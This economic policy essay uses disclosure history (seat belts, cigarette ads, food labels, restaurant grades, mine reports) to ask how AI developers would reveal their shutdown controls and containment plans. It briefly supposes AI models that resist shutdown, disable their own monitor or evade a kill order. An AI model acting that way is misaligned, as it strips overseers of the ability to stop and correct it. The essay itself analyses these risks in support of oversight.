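GM, the largest carmaker, was the most reluctant to offer seat belts. Ronan quotes a critic who said GM believed that anything that made driving look less than fun was bad for business. In public, GM's executives said instead that belts might cause injuries and that customers rejected them. In 1955 GM's safety engineer chaired an industry committee that called it unethical to recommend belts before anyone knew whether they protected people in major collisions. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the industry never published it.

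Many people thought they were safer if a crash threw them clear of the car, or feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking one. These objections, which Ronan records, had little to do with belts making cars seem dangerous. Researchers at Cornell University had found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury, and that fires and submersions each occurred in no more than 0.3% of accidents that injured someone. In the signalling model's terms, buyers underestimated how much belts reduced risk. Some of their distrust was sensible, since 26 of the 39 belt brands that Consumers Union tested in 1956 failed.

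Ford tried to change buyers' minds about safety with its 1956 models. Every car had stronger door latches, a safer mirror and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the force of a crash, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and padding. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% and set aside a third of it for safety. By January 1956 GM's Chevrolet had pulled ahead in sales, and Ford's management ordered its publicists to play down safety. The industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a museum catalogue entry, also reports that the campaign did not increase sales.

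Ford's sales fell 25.5% that year, but the whole industry's fell 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Chevrolet had restyled its cars, while Ford had barely changed its own. The new safety options also sold well compared with other options in their first year.

| Option on Ford cars | Year introduced | Buyers who ordered it that year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
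| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | 11% to 14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

The seat belt range comes from two figures in Ronan's history, 11.2% and "one out of every seven". Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress that demand for belts had far exceeded the company's expectations and that dealers had run short.

The 1956 figures are strong evidence against the claim that safety features drove buyers away from Ford, but only weak evidence that the features attracted buyers. Some Ford officials credited the campaign with 200,000 extra sales, but they were comparing sales with what they had expected to sell. Ford's market share rose again in 1957, to 30.4%, after the company had gone back to advertising style and performance.

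*The Greatest Show of Love* (University of Illinois Archives, 2022) notes that Ford's reasons for retreating are still in dispute. The safety campaigner Ralph Nader wrote that a GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales to object to the campaign, and that GM thought talk of collisions would hurt the whole industry. Some models of unaware customers predict such an effect. Industry sales fell by more than a quarter in 1956, but one company's advertisements, which also promoted style and horsepower, are unlikely to have caused so large a drop.

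### Tablets for people near nuclear plants

A serious nuclear accident can release radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland and can cause cancer, especially in children. Potassium iodide protects the gland by filling it with harmless iodine. The drug is cheap, but people must take it before exposure or within a few hours after it, so they need to have it nearby.

The physicist Frank von Hippel (1980) belonged to a group that in 1975 urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stockpile the drug potassium iodide. The NRC still had no stockpile in March 1979, when the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania forced officials to rush in 250,000 bottles. NRC staff later cited the risk of side effects, then suggested that evacuation might be better, and finally calculated that a stockpile was barely worth its cost. That calculation used accident odds that the NRC had already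 disowned. Von Hippel suspected that the staff's real worry was that visible preparations might convince the public that a large release of radioactive material was "not only possible but probable".

The NRC's own papers offer little direct support for his suspicion. In 1989 Peter Crane, an NRC lawyer, filed a formal dissent against the staff's argument that it was cheaper to treat thyroid disease after an accident than to prevent it. In *Review of Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) on Stockpiling Potassium Iodide*, Speis, Congel and colleagues rejected Crane's case without mentioning public confidence. Their reasons were the cost and the fact that the drug protects only one organ from one element, and only if people get it in time.

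One comment in Crane's dissent comes closer. In 1983 the radiation specialist Eugene Saenger cited the enormous investments in unfinished nuclear plants and citizens' worries about safety, and concluded that it was not useful for government agencies to debate thyroid protection. But emergency planning for nuclear plants already included drills and warning sirens, which are much more noticeable than a drug in a warehouse. It is very unlikely that a regulator determined to avoid visible reminders of an accident would have accepted them.

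The technical objections also continued after the NRC's resistance ended. In January 2001, the NRC ruled that states with nuclear plants must at least consider potassium iodide, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Thyroid-Blocking Potassium Iodide in Growing Demand*. The National Research Council's *Distribution and Administration of Potassium Iodide* (2004) recommended making tablets available to everyone aged 40 or younger who lived near a plant. But *Managing Terrorism or Accidental Nuclear Errors, Preparing for Iodine-131 Emergencies* recounts that in 2008 the White House waived a law offering tablets for people within 20 miles, on the grounds that evacuation and control of contaminated food were better protection.

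The public's reaction to iodine tablets seems to depend on how worried people already are. IEEE Spectrum reports that after the September 2001 attacks, town councils and private citizens called the NRC to ask where they could get a supply. Japan offers tablets in advance to people living near its nuclear plants, but *Risk perception of the pre-distribution of stable iodine to guardians of children* (Matsunaga, Orita and colleagues, 2021) notes that the number who have received them is limited. This low uptake looks more like indifference than panic, although some people may decline the tablets because they find them frightening.

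### Cigarette advertising in the 1950s

Cigarette companies deliberately reminded customers of the dangers of smoking, because each hoped to look safer than its rivals. *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (Calfee, 1986) collects slogans from as far back as the 1920s. One, "Not a cough in a carload", promised relief from smoker's cough while reminding smokers that they might get it.

In 1950, two studies found a strong correlation between smoking and lung cancer. Lorillard, which had 6% of the market, launched Kent in 1952 with a filter that greatly reduced tar. Its television advertisements showed the dark residue the filter caught. Philip Morris promised that its cigarette "takes the fear out of smoking". All four smaller manufacturers used this "fear advertising", but the two largest, which together had 59% of the market, never did.

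Alarming advertisements can increase a small cigarette company's sales while reducing a large one's, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Out of every 100 cigarettes sold, a company with 6% of the market sells six. If the advertisements cut total sales to 94 but raise the company's share to 7%, it sells about 6.6. A company whose share rises from 35% to 36% goes from selling 35 cigarettes to selling about 33.8. A small AI developer might likewise profit from publicising a danger that the market leaders would prefer not to mention.

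Cigarette sales per person had risen almost every year since 1931, but they fell by 3% in 1953 and another 6% in 1954. Filter brands grew from 1% or 2% of sales in 1950 to more than 10% by the end of 1954. Some people evidently smoked less, while others switched to brands with a visible safeguard. The cancer research would probably have reduced sales even without the advertisements. Calfee's best evidence that the advertisements mattered is that sales recovered in 1955, after the advertisements had stopped, and remained strong as the medical evidence against smoking grew stronger.

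Calfee blames the FTC for ending cigarette advertising that played on health fears. In the autumn of 1954, the FTC circulated draft rules against mentioning throats, lungs or doctors, or claiming that smoking had or lacked any physical effect. Solow (2001), in *Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, used industry documents and an analysis of the advertisements to argue that the companies colluded to end this advertising themselves. If Solow is right, companies can stop competing to look safest without a regulator's involvement, once they recognise that the competition is reducing sales for all of them.

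After health claims ended, the filters got worse. Kent cigarettes yielded six times as much tar in 1955 as in 1952. In 1957, magazines published new measurements showing that most filter cigarettes were no better than plain ones. Companies began to compete on tar figures, and average tar and nicotine fell by nearly 40% by the end of 1959. The FTC negotiated an end to tar claims in 1960, and *Reader's Digest* found almost no further improvement between 1961 and 1963. Tar was an imperfect measure of danger, because smokers could inhale more deeply, but companies lowered it while customers could compare brands and largely stopped when they no longer could.

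Cigarette sales fell during the fear advertising but held up well during the later contest over tar. Customers may find a number describing a safeguard less alarming than a slogan about the harm it prevents. But by 1957 many worried smokers had already quit or switched to filters, so the two periods are not directly comparable.

### Warnings that reduced demand, and warnings that raised it

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning by showing it to only some people. *Effect of Front-of-Package Information, Fruit Imagery, and High–Added Sugar Warning Labels* (Musicus, Roberto and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 5,005 parents of young children. When packages carried a warning and the number of teaspoons of added sugar, 15.6% fewer parents chose a drink high in added sugar, and the added sugar in the drinks parents chose fell by 14.2%.

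Those parents chose while looking at the warning. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, tested the effect of a delay between the warning and the purchase or delivery. They showed people in Israel advertisements with or without a side-effect warning. Smokers could order cigarettes for delivery within a day or in three months. Women who used artificial sweetener could buy some immediately or two weeks later, and men rated a hair-loss drug from 1 to 7, also either immediately or two weeks later.

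| Product and timing | Average without warning | Average with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, delivery within a day | 3.00 packs | 0.75 packs |
| Cigarettes, delivery in three months | 0.87 packs | 5.16 packs |
| Sweetener, offered immediately | 5.50 packages | 0.33 packages |
| Sweetener, offered two weeks later | 0.80 packages | 2.92 packages |
| Hair-loss drug, rated immediately | 4.29 | 3.17 |
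| Hair-loss drug, rated two weeks later | 3.35 | 4.94 |

Steinhart and colleagues propose that people gradually focus less on the particular side effect but keep the impression that the advertisement was honest. The hair-loss experiment supports this. At first, the warning did not affect how much men trusted the advertisement, but two weeks later those who had seen the warning rated the advertisement's trustworthiness at 4.88, compared with 3.35 for those who had not.

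The reversal needs confirmation from larger studies. These groups averaged fewer than 20 people, several of the differences were barely significant, and a few large orders could have shifted the averages. In the sweetener experiment, the biggest change over time was a sharp drop in purchases among women who had seen no warning. A theory about remembering warnings does not obviously explain that drop.

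If the effect is real, an AI developer that admits a weakness might lose customers who are about to sign a contract but gain trust among those who will buy next year. But it might not get credit for volunteering the information. When Steinhart and colleagues tried to test whether voluntary warnings had a different effect, most participants did not believe the warning was voluntary.

### Food labels in Chile

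In June 2016, Chile began requiring warnings on the front of packaged foods high in sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat, with a separate label for each limit a product exceeded. The first limits for sugar and calories were 22.5 grams and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams of food. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) uses the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers to study the policy's effects on breakfast cereals, about 60% of which received at least one label.

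Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26.4% relative to unlabelled ones. To find out what shoppers would have believed without labels, Barahona and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina. Respondents knew fairly well which cereals were sugary but had a poor idea of which were high in calories. When a label appeared on a cereal that people had thought was low in calories, its sales fell by about 40% and stayed down. When the label confirmed what people already believed, sales dipped but recovered within six months.

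The labels also led companies to change their recipes. Of 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 had dropped below it by 2018, and eight of those sat right at the limit. Average sugar content fell by 11.5% and calories by 2.8%. Prices of unlabelled cereals rose by 5.5% relative to labelled ones, partly because healthier recipes may cost more. Barahona and colleagues estimate that consumers gained 70% more from the policy than they would have if companies had not changed their recipes and prices.

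A label for AI products with adequate shutdown controls might similarly give developers a reason to build those controls. It would also tempt some developers to build the cheapest control that qualified, just as some cereal makers removed barely enough sugar to avoid a warning label.

Barahona and colleagues cite research by Araya and others which found that the labels reduced demand for cereals but not for chocolates or cookies, perhaps because people don't expect chocolate to be healthy. Across many kinds of food, Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle found in *Food Labeling Policies* that sugar intake fell by 9% and calorie intake by 6%. Shoppers mostly switched to another product of the same kind rather than giving up the category, as GM had supposedly feared car buyers would. Chilean shoppers could find an unlabelled cereal on the same shelf, whereas smokers in 1953 had no clearly safe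 cigarette to switch to.

### From belts and labels to stop buttons

Unlike Chile's labels, which marked a hazard, a stop button offers protection from one. The button is probably less alarming, because it doesn't specify a particular harm and printers and treadmills also have one. A notice that an AI agent may ignore instructions would be news to many users, who might react as Chilean shoppers did to cereals they had wrongly thought healthy. A developer worried about its image therefore has more reason to hide the warning than the button.

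Most users may ignore a stop button, as Nash's customers ignored their seat belts. But they have less reason to resent the button, because they don't have to use it until something goes wrong, whereas a seat belt takes some effort on every journey. Worried business customers are more likely to value it, as worried smokers valued filters.

Cigarette filters also show that a safeguard can reassure people without working. Filtered cigarettes rose from 10% of cigarette sales in 1954 to 35% in 1957, while the filters were letting through more tar. Smokers could see that a cigarette had a filter but not how much tar it removed. Similarly, customers can see a stop button without knowing whether it will halt an agent that has started work on another company's servers. Cigarette makers improved their filters only after magazines tested them and published the results.

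## What happens when disclosure is required by law

When a law requires every company to publish the same facts, researchers can see what some companies had withheld and whether publishing it changed anything. The best-studied cases involve salad dressing, restaurant kitchens, mines and heart surgery. In each, someone already had the information before the law made it public or more prominent. AI safety is different because developers can often choose not to run the tests that would produce the information.

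### Salad dressing

American food makers could choose whether to print nutrition labels until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required them on most products in the 1990s. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) studied the change using supermarket sales of salad dressing. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, while most of the higher-fat ones did not. Unraveling had therefore started but stopped partway. Shoppers could reasonably guess that an unlabelled dressing was not low in fat, but unlabelled dressings varied widely, and shoppers couldn't tell which had the most fat.

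Sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly once they had to carry labels. Shoppers had evidently learned something, but they hadn't necessarily been naive before. Suppose that unlabelled dressings contained 20, 30 or 40 grams of fat per 100 grams, and that sceptical shoppers correctly assumed an average of 30. Labels would still reduce sales of the 40-gram dressing, because shoppers would discover that it had more fat than they had assumed.

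The silence of so many makers is better evidence that buyers were naive. Neither the cost of disclosure nor doubt about what the makers knew explains that silence well, because they knew their own recipes and labels were cheap and believable. Some makers, though, may have thought that people who wanted a rich dressing did not care about fat.

An AI developer is in a similar position when it decides whether to say that it can halt its agents. A law requiring developers to say whether they can would mainly reveal which of the silent ones have a shutdown control.

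### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a grade card after each inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C, while cards for lower scores showed the number. Each city in the county decided whether its restaurants had to display the cards, so for a time some restaurants could choose whether to display theirs.

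Ginger Jin, who later worked on the laboratory game with secret numbers, and Phillip Leslie studied the grades in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They combined inspection records and tax data for 13,544 restaurants with hospital records from across California.

| Estimated effect of the grade cards | Display compulsory | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection scores | +5.3% | +3.9% |
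| Revenue of restaurants with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue of restaurants with a B | +0.7% | Not clearly different from an A |
| Revenue of restaurants with a C | −1% | Not clearly different from an A |
| Hospital admissions for food-borne illness | −20% | −13% |

Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Afterwards, where restaurants had to display their cards, an A grade was worth nearly $15,000 a year to a restaurant with average revenue of about $260,000.

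Scores rose almost as much where display was voluntary, which could be a sign of unraveling. Jin and Leslie cautioned against that conclusion because restaurants may have been preparing for display to become compulsory. They also suspected that some restaurants with a B were hiding their cards. News coverage had stressed that display was compulsory, so diners probably assumed that a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet. Similarly, firms with bad news in Dye's model can stay silent because others cannot distinguish them from firms with no news.

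The cards also seem to have changed how inspectors behaved. Scores bunched at exactly 90, the lowest A, and Jin and Leslie thought the most plausible explanation was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Some of the rise in scores therefore probably did not reflect better hygiene, so the fall in hospital admissions became the main evidence that food had become safer.

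### The dispute over food poisoning

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the Los Angeles study. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the study's illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had assumed the finding was right when they began designing a trial of grading in Seattle. To plan the trial, they collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009, whereas the original study had used records for 1995 to 1999.

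In the longer records, food-borne illness in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and was already falling when restaurant grading began. Southern California had had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants, yet its reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

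Ho and his co-authors then applied the original statistical method to the other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading policy in those years. They found about the same reduction in illness as in Los Angeles. The original analysis had compared Los Angeles with all of California, including northern counties that the outbreak had missed. It had also assumed that, outside Los Angeles, food-borne illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend, when one was falling and the other rising. After correcting both problems, the researchers no longer found an effect from the grades.

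In a reply published the same year, Jin and Leslie maintained that hospital admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall did not differ significantly from that in the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene throughout the region.

*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) gives good reasons to doubt that it did. Illness rates in Southern California had been falling since 1994. If the grades had been responsible for the improvement, it should have begun in Los Angeles and spread gradually, because inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. The apparent effect instead showed up in the first quarter of 1998 across all of Southern California, an area of more than 55,000 square miles.

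After the reanalysis, there is little evidence either way on whether the grades affected health. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues caution that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the illness.

The revenue finding has held up best. Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine it, but a later San Francisco experiment with the review site Yelp is consistent with it. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%, and warned restaurants were less likely to get a second warning.

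The finding that inspection scores rose also remains valid, but it is weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. Daniel Ho had already criticised grading in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project reports that he found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring among New York inspectors.

A safety grade for AI developers could go wrong in the same way. Developers just short of an A would press graders to be more lenient, and customers might reward an A even if the graders had become so. A measurement that depends less on the grader's judgement, such as the number of minutes a developer takes to halt all its agents in a drill, would be harder to skew in the developer's favour.

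### Mine-safety records that were already public

The US Mine Safety and Health Administration publishes mines' safety records on its website. After an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners in April 2010, Congress required mining companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to repeat those records in their financial reports. It put the requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) covers violations, citations, related penalties and legal actions, and deaths. A company must also file a separate notice when it receives certain serious orders, such as one warning of imminent danger.

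Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared mines owned by companies subject to the disclosure rule with mines owned by other companies. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the business school where three of them worked, reports that safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the companies spent time or money on safety, not just on paperwork. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* notes that the researchers counted citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections would not explain the fall in citations.

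The records in the financial reports were already available to investors on the agency's website. The rule probably worked by bringing them to the attention of people who had never looked there, including some investors, who were an unaware audience in the terms of the earlier models. When a company reported an imminent danger order in an SEC filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. The median share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse.

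Some of the improvement may have had other causes. Large listed companies probably faced more public pressure than private ones after Upper Big Branch, which would have led them to improve more even without the rule. Injury figures also depend partly on what mine operators report.

Woody objects that the rule stretches the legal idea of materiality, under which companies must tell investors what matters to their investment decisions. The reactions of share prices and mutual funds weaken this objection, since investors evidently did care. Her other complaint, that the rule does nothing for miners whose employers do not report to the SEC, is harder to answer.

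These results suggest that where an AI developer's disclosure appears can matter as much as what it contains. A developer may mention a failed shutdown test deep in a technical document that few investors open. Repeating that result in a financial report could put pressure on the developer, even though it reveals nothing new. This would work only if the developer has outside investors who can sell their shares or refuse it more money.

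### Surgeons and their sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards showing how often individual surgeons' or hospitals' heart-bypass patients died. Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003) concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of the paper, the problem was that surgeons and hospitals could improve their figures by avoiding very sick patients.

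Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, each with a 1% risk of dying, and ten very sick ones, each with a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 2.9%. If she refuses the ten sick patients, it falls to 1%, although she is no better at surgery. The people who most needed an operation must then go elsewhere or do without. Report cards can adjust for how ill patients are, but a surgeon may notice frailty that isn't in the records.

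Leslie gave a similar warning about extending his own findings. He said that if health insurance plans were graded, they might change their behaviour to earn a good grade even where the criteria did not suit them (Stanford GSB, 2005). Chilean cereal makers responded to warning labels in much the same way, reducing calories exactly to the legal limit.

Ranking AI developers by how few incidents they detect would favor the developer that monitored its agents least. Comparing how often developers' agents misbehave makes sense only if the developers monitor those agents equally closely.

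### Disclosures that people ignore

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because most people don't read the documents that companies must give them, and those who do seldom understand them well enough to choose better. Lawmakers keep adding requirements anyway, because disclosure seems to cost the government little and offends almost nobody. With each new document, people have less attention for the others.

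In 2011, Ben-Shahar and Schneider called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure", although Ho and colleagues note that the pair at one point treated the Los Angeles restaurant grades as a success. Ben-Shahar and Schneider later expressed doubts about the fall in illness attributed to the grades. Ho and colleagues also cite research on nursing homes and schools. Published ratings led patients to choose better nursing homes, but the effect was minimal. School grades affected local house prices at first, but the effect faded because the grades were so erratic.

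This criticism is most convincing when a disclosure depends on ordinary customers reading it. Few people who use electricity from coal have looked up a mine's injury record, but fund managers read the financial reports and sold shares. Disclosure can work even if only a few people read it, as long as they have enough money or authority to make the company respond. A long report on an AI model's safety is therefore unlikely to affect people who use the model to write emails, but it might affect a bank that is about to give the model access to its accounts.

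### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

AI developers run many of their own safety tests, so they can avoid an embarrassing result by not looking for it. Restaurants and mine owners could not do this, because inspectors scored the kitchens and the government issued the mine citations. Charnock and colleagues reported METR's concern about this kind of avoidance, which economists have also studied in other industries.

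*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that do not know how dangerous their products are, but can pay to find out and can then prove the result to their customers. If a firm says nothing, customers cannot tell whether it found bad news or never looked.

In an example of the model with invented numbers, a product's average harm per unit is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and customers bear that harm. Each firm is the only seller of its product, which costs nothing to make. Its ten potential customers value the product at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 10, before subtracting the harm they expect. The firm charges whatever price earns it the most.

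| Harm customers expect | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the firm proves a good result) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 (the average product) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4.67 (a silent firm, if disclosure is voluntary) | 2.67 | 2.67 | 7.1 |
| 6 (the firm reveals a bad result) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the law requires firms to disclose what they know, customers assume that a silent firm has not tested, so they expect average harm and the firm earns 9. A firm that tests earns 16 or 4, depending on the result, for an average of 10, so testing is worth only 1 to the firm.

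If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that gets a good result publishes it and earns 16, while a firm that gets a bad one stays silent. If half of all firms can test for 3 and the others would have to pay 8, only the firms with the cheaper test will use it. Two-thirds of the silent firms are then untested and one-third are hiding a bad result, so customers expect a silent firm's product to cause 4.67 in harm. A firm that tests earns either 16 or 7.1, an average of about 11.6, while a firm that doesn't test earns 7.1. Testing is therefore worth about 4.4 under voluntary disclosure, which is more than the 3 some firms would pay but less than the 8 the others would.

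Voluntary disclosure makes testing more valuable, partly because a firm can withhold a bad result. It also gives firms more to lose by not testing, since customers suspect that an untested firm may be hiding a bad result. In this example, half of the firms test when disclosure is voluntary, and half of those publish a good result. When disclosure is compulsory, testing costs every firm more than it is worth, so no firm tests and there is nothing to disclose.

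Unraveling stops partway under the voluntary rule, as it does in Dye's model. In Dye's model, chance determines which firms are informed, but here firms choose whether to become informed, and the disclosure rule affects that choice.

Polinsky and Shavell do not conclude that voluntary disclosure is always better. Voluntary disclosure leaves some customers buying dangerous products that they would have avoided had they known the test results, and makes others warier of untested products than they should be. It may also encourage tests that cost more than they are worth. In the example, the information from voluntary disclosure is worth an average of 0.5 per firm to society, while the tests cost an average of 1.5, so compulsory disclosure is better even though nobody learns anything under it. If nine firms in ten could test for 1.2 and the rest could not afford to, the information would be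 worth about 1.2 per firm and cost about 1.1, making voluntary disclosure slightly better.

AI safety tests are probably more valuable to the public than the tests in this model. A firm in the model can learn how dangerous its product is but cannot make it safer, whereas an AI developer that finds a fault can often fix it. The model also includes only harm to customers, but a dangerous AI system may harm many other people. Compulsory disclosure therefore does more harm by discouraging tests of AI than by discouraging tests of the products in the example.

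Required disclosure deters testing less when a developer can fix the faults it finds, because it can announce a fault and its repair together. The deterrent is strongest for faults that the developer does not know how to repair. If it suspects that its model sometimes resists shutdown and has no fix, a test can only lead to an admission that customers, regulators and lawyers will read.

A duty to disclose would probably have little effect on tests that customers already demand, or on tests that outsiders can run themselves once a model is on sale. It is most likely to discourage expensive, unusual tests on models that the developer uses only internally. Polinsky and Shavell did not measure how much testing real firms give up, so the size of the problem for AI developers is unknown.

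### How liability changes the result

Polinsky and Shavell also considered what happens if firms must pay for the harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Firms in the model take exactly the required care, so they never pay and customers still bear the harm. Compulsory disclosure therefore discourages testing, as it does when firms aren't liable.

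Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers know they will be fully compensated, so they do not care how dangerous the product is, and disclosing a test result does not affect sales. Whether disclosure is voluntary or compulsory therefore makes no difference.

Firms still have a reason to test under strict liability, because they can use the result to predict how much compensation they will owe and set their price accordingly. In the example, a firm that learns its product causes a harm of 6 would charge 8 and sell two units, while one that learns the harm is 2 would charge 6 and sell four. The higher price discourages people from buying the more dangerous product, even if they know nothing about the danger.

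But strict liability does not restore all the testing that firms do under voluntary disclosure. In the example, the test is worth 1 to the firm, the same as under compulsory disclosure without liability. Strict liability gives firms more reason to test when they can repair the problems they find, because each repair reduces the compensation they have to pay.

Firms may even want to publish bad news if customers can protect themselves. A developer that had to pay for every file its agent deleted would want customers to know about the danger so they could keep backups. Polinsky and Shavell note that courts would also have to reduce or refuse compensation to careless customers, who would otherwise have little reason to take precautions.

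The two disclosure rules are equivalent only if victims are fully compensated, which is realistic for deleted files but not for the worst AI accidents. No developer could pay for a catastrophe, and victims of a smaller accident may not be able to prove which company's system was responsible. When compensation falls short, people again have reason to care about the danger, and developers have reason not to look for it.

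### Requiring the tests as well

A government can prevent a disclosure law from discouraging tests by making the tests compulsory too, because a developer that has to run a test cannot protect itself by staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell observe that if regulators could perfectly control what firms find out, requiring firms to disclose it would be desirable.

Regulators know too little to choose the required tests perfectly. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but they need not test them for a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. A list of compulsory AI tests would have similar gaps. It might require a developer to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but not whether the model would disable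 its own monitor. The developer would still have an incentive to avoid the second test.

Compulsory tests can also cost more than they are worth. In the example, requiring every firm to test would cost an average of 5.5 per firm and produce information worth 1.5. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a regulator may not know what testing costs each firm. This is a good reason to reserve compulsory AI tests for dangers that could seriously harm outsiders, whose losses a developer would otherwise ignore.

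A developer could also comply with a testing rule by testing badly. If it asks a model only a few easy questions, it may truthfully report that it found nothing alarming. A rule would therefore have to specify how thorough the testing must be, or assign the testing to someone with no stake in the result.

Shutdown controls are easier to test than most aspects of AI safety. A regulator could, without warning, order a developer to halt all its agents, time how long it takes, and check whether any are still running. Neither would need to understand why the model behaves as it does.

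A duty to test is also easier to enforce than a duty to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the government can sometimes discover what a silent firm knows, because it can demand documents and question employees under oath. If the law required only disclosure, a silent developer could say it had nothing to report, and officials would have to use these powers to show that it had broken the law. If the law also required testing, the missing report would be enough to show a violation.

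## What AI developers show of their shutdown controls

Outsiders who cannot order a shutdown drill must judge AI developers' shutdown controls mainly from what the companies publish or choose to tell researchers. They can learn a lot about the stop buttons in products, but much less about whether a developer can halt its own models.

### Stop buttons for users

Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents in their index. To qualify, an agent had to be publicly available, suited to general-purpose work and able to use software tools at least three times on its own. Each researcher covered particular topics across all 30 agents, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. The results describe the products as of the end of 2025.

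Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, four ran autonomously without one, and six were in neither group. Some of those six may be chat assistants that wait for the user's next message after each reply, which makes a stop button less important.

Several developers remind users of danger more strongly than a stop button would. Four agents ask for approval before risky steps such as logging in or paying, and three ask before they edit files or run commands. Five offer a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions as they happen. Developers would probably not interrupt a purchase to ask for permission if they thought visible safeguards frightened people away.

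Perplexity's Comet doesn't ask for such approvals once a task has begun. Convenience is as plausible a reason for this as concern for image, because an agent that keeps asking for permission saves its user less time.

### Controls for business customers

The signalling model suggests that developers should be more willing to show controls to business customers, who already worry about agents, than to consumers, but the index provides slight evidence against this. Three of its 13 business products (HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n) were autonomous agents with no documented stop mechanism, compared with one of the other 17 products. Business products also had the most gaps in their public safety information, with 66% of entries blank, compared with 44% for chat assistants. The difference in stop mechanisms rests on only four products, so it could easily be due to chance.

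Some makers may see stopping an agent as the customer's job. HubSpot lets customers decide which of an agent's actions need approval. The makers of n8n and of Alibaba's MobileAgent, the fourth agent without a documented way to stop it, publish the code that runs the agent. Customers who run that code on their own computers can presumably end the program without a built-in stop button.

Some business platforms can stop all their agents but not just one. The more likely reason is that a selective control takes more engineering. Fear of looking dangerous cannot easily explain the difference, because a control that stops every agent is at least as noticeable as one that stops a single agent.

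Salesforce's MuleSoft evidently expects customers to pay for that engineering. It calls its product "Agent Kill Switch", and Axios quotes its promise that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". The name suggests that the company isn't worried about alarming its customers, but a firm that sells a safeguard separately profits when customers worry about agents. Salesforce also sells agents, however, so it does have an image to protect. The product's existence doesn't show that many businesses are buying it.

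### Containment plans

A containment plan sets out how a developer would restrict or stop a model that is acting against its operator's controls. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards scored five AI companies from 0 to 5 on six safety practices, and containment plans had the lowest average, 1.2. OpenAI scored 3, while Anthropic and Meta scored 0. According to ZURB's *anthropic left opus 46 live after it produced banned content*, OpenAI led mostly because it had paused work and described the steps it took. Meta showed no evidence of a plan.

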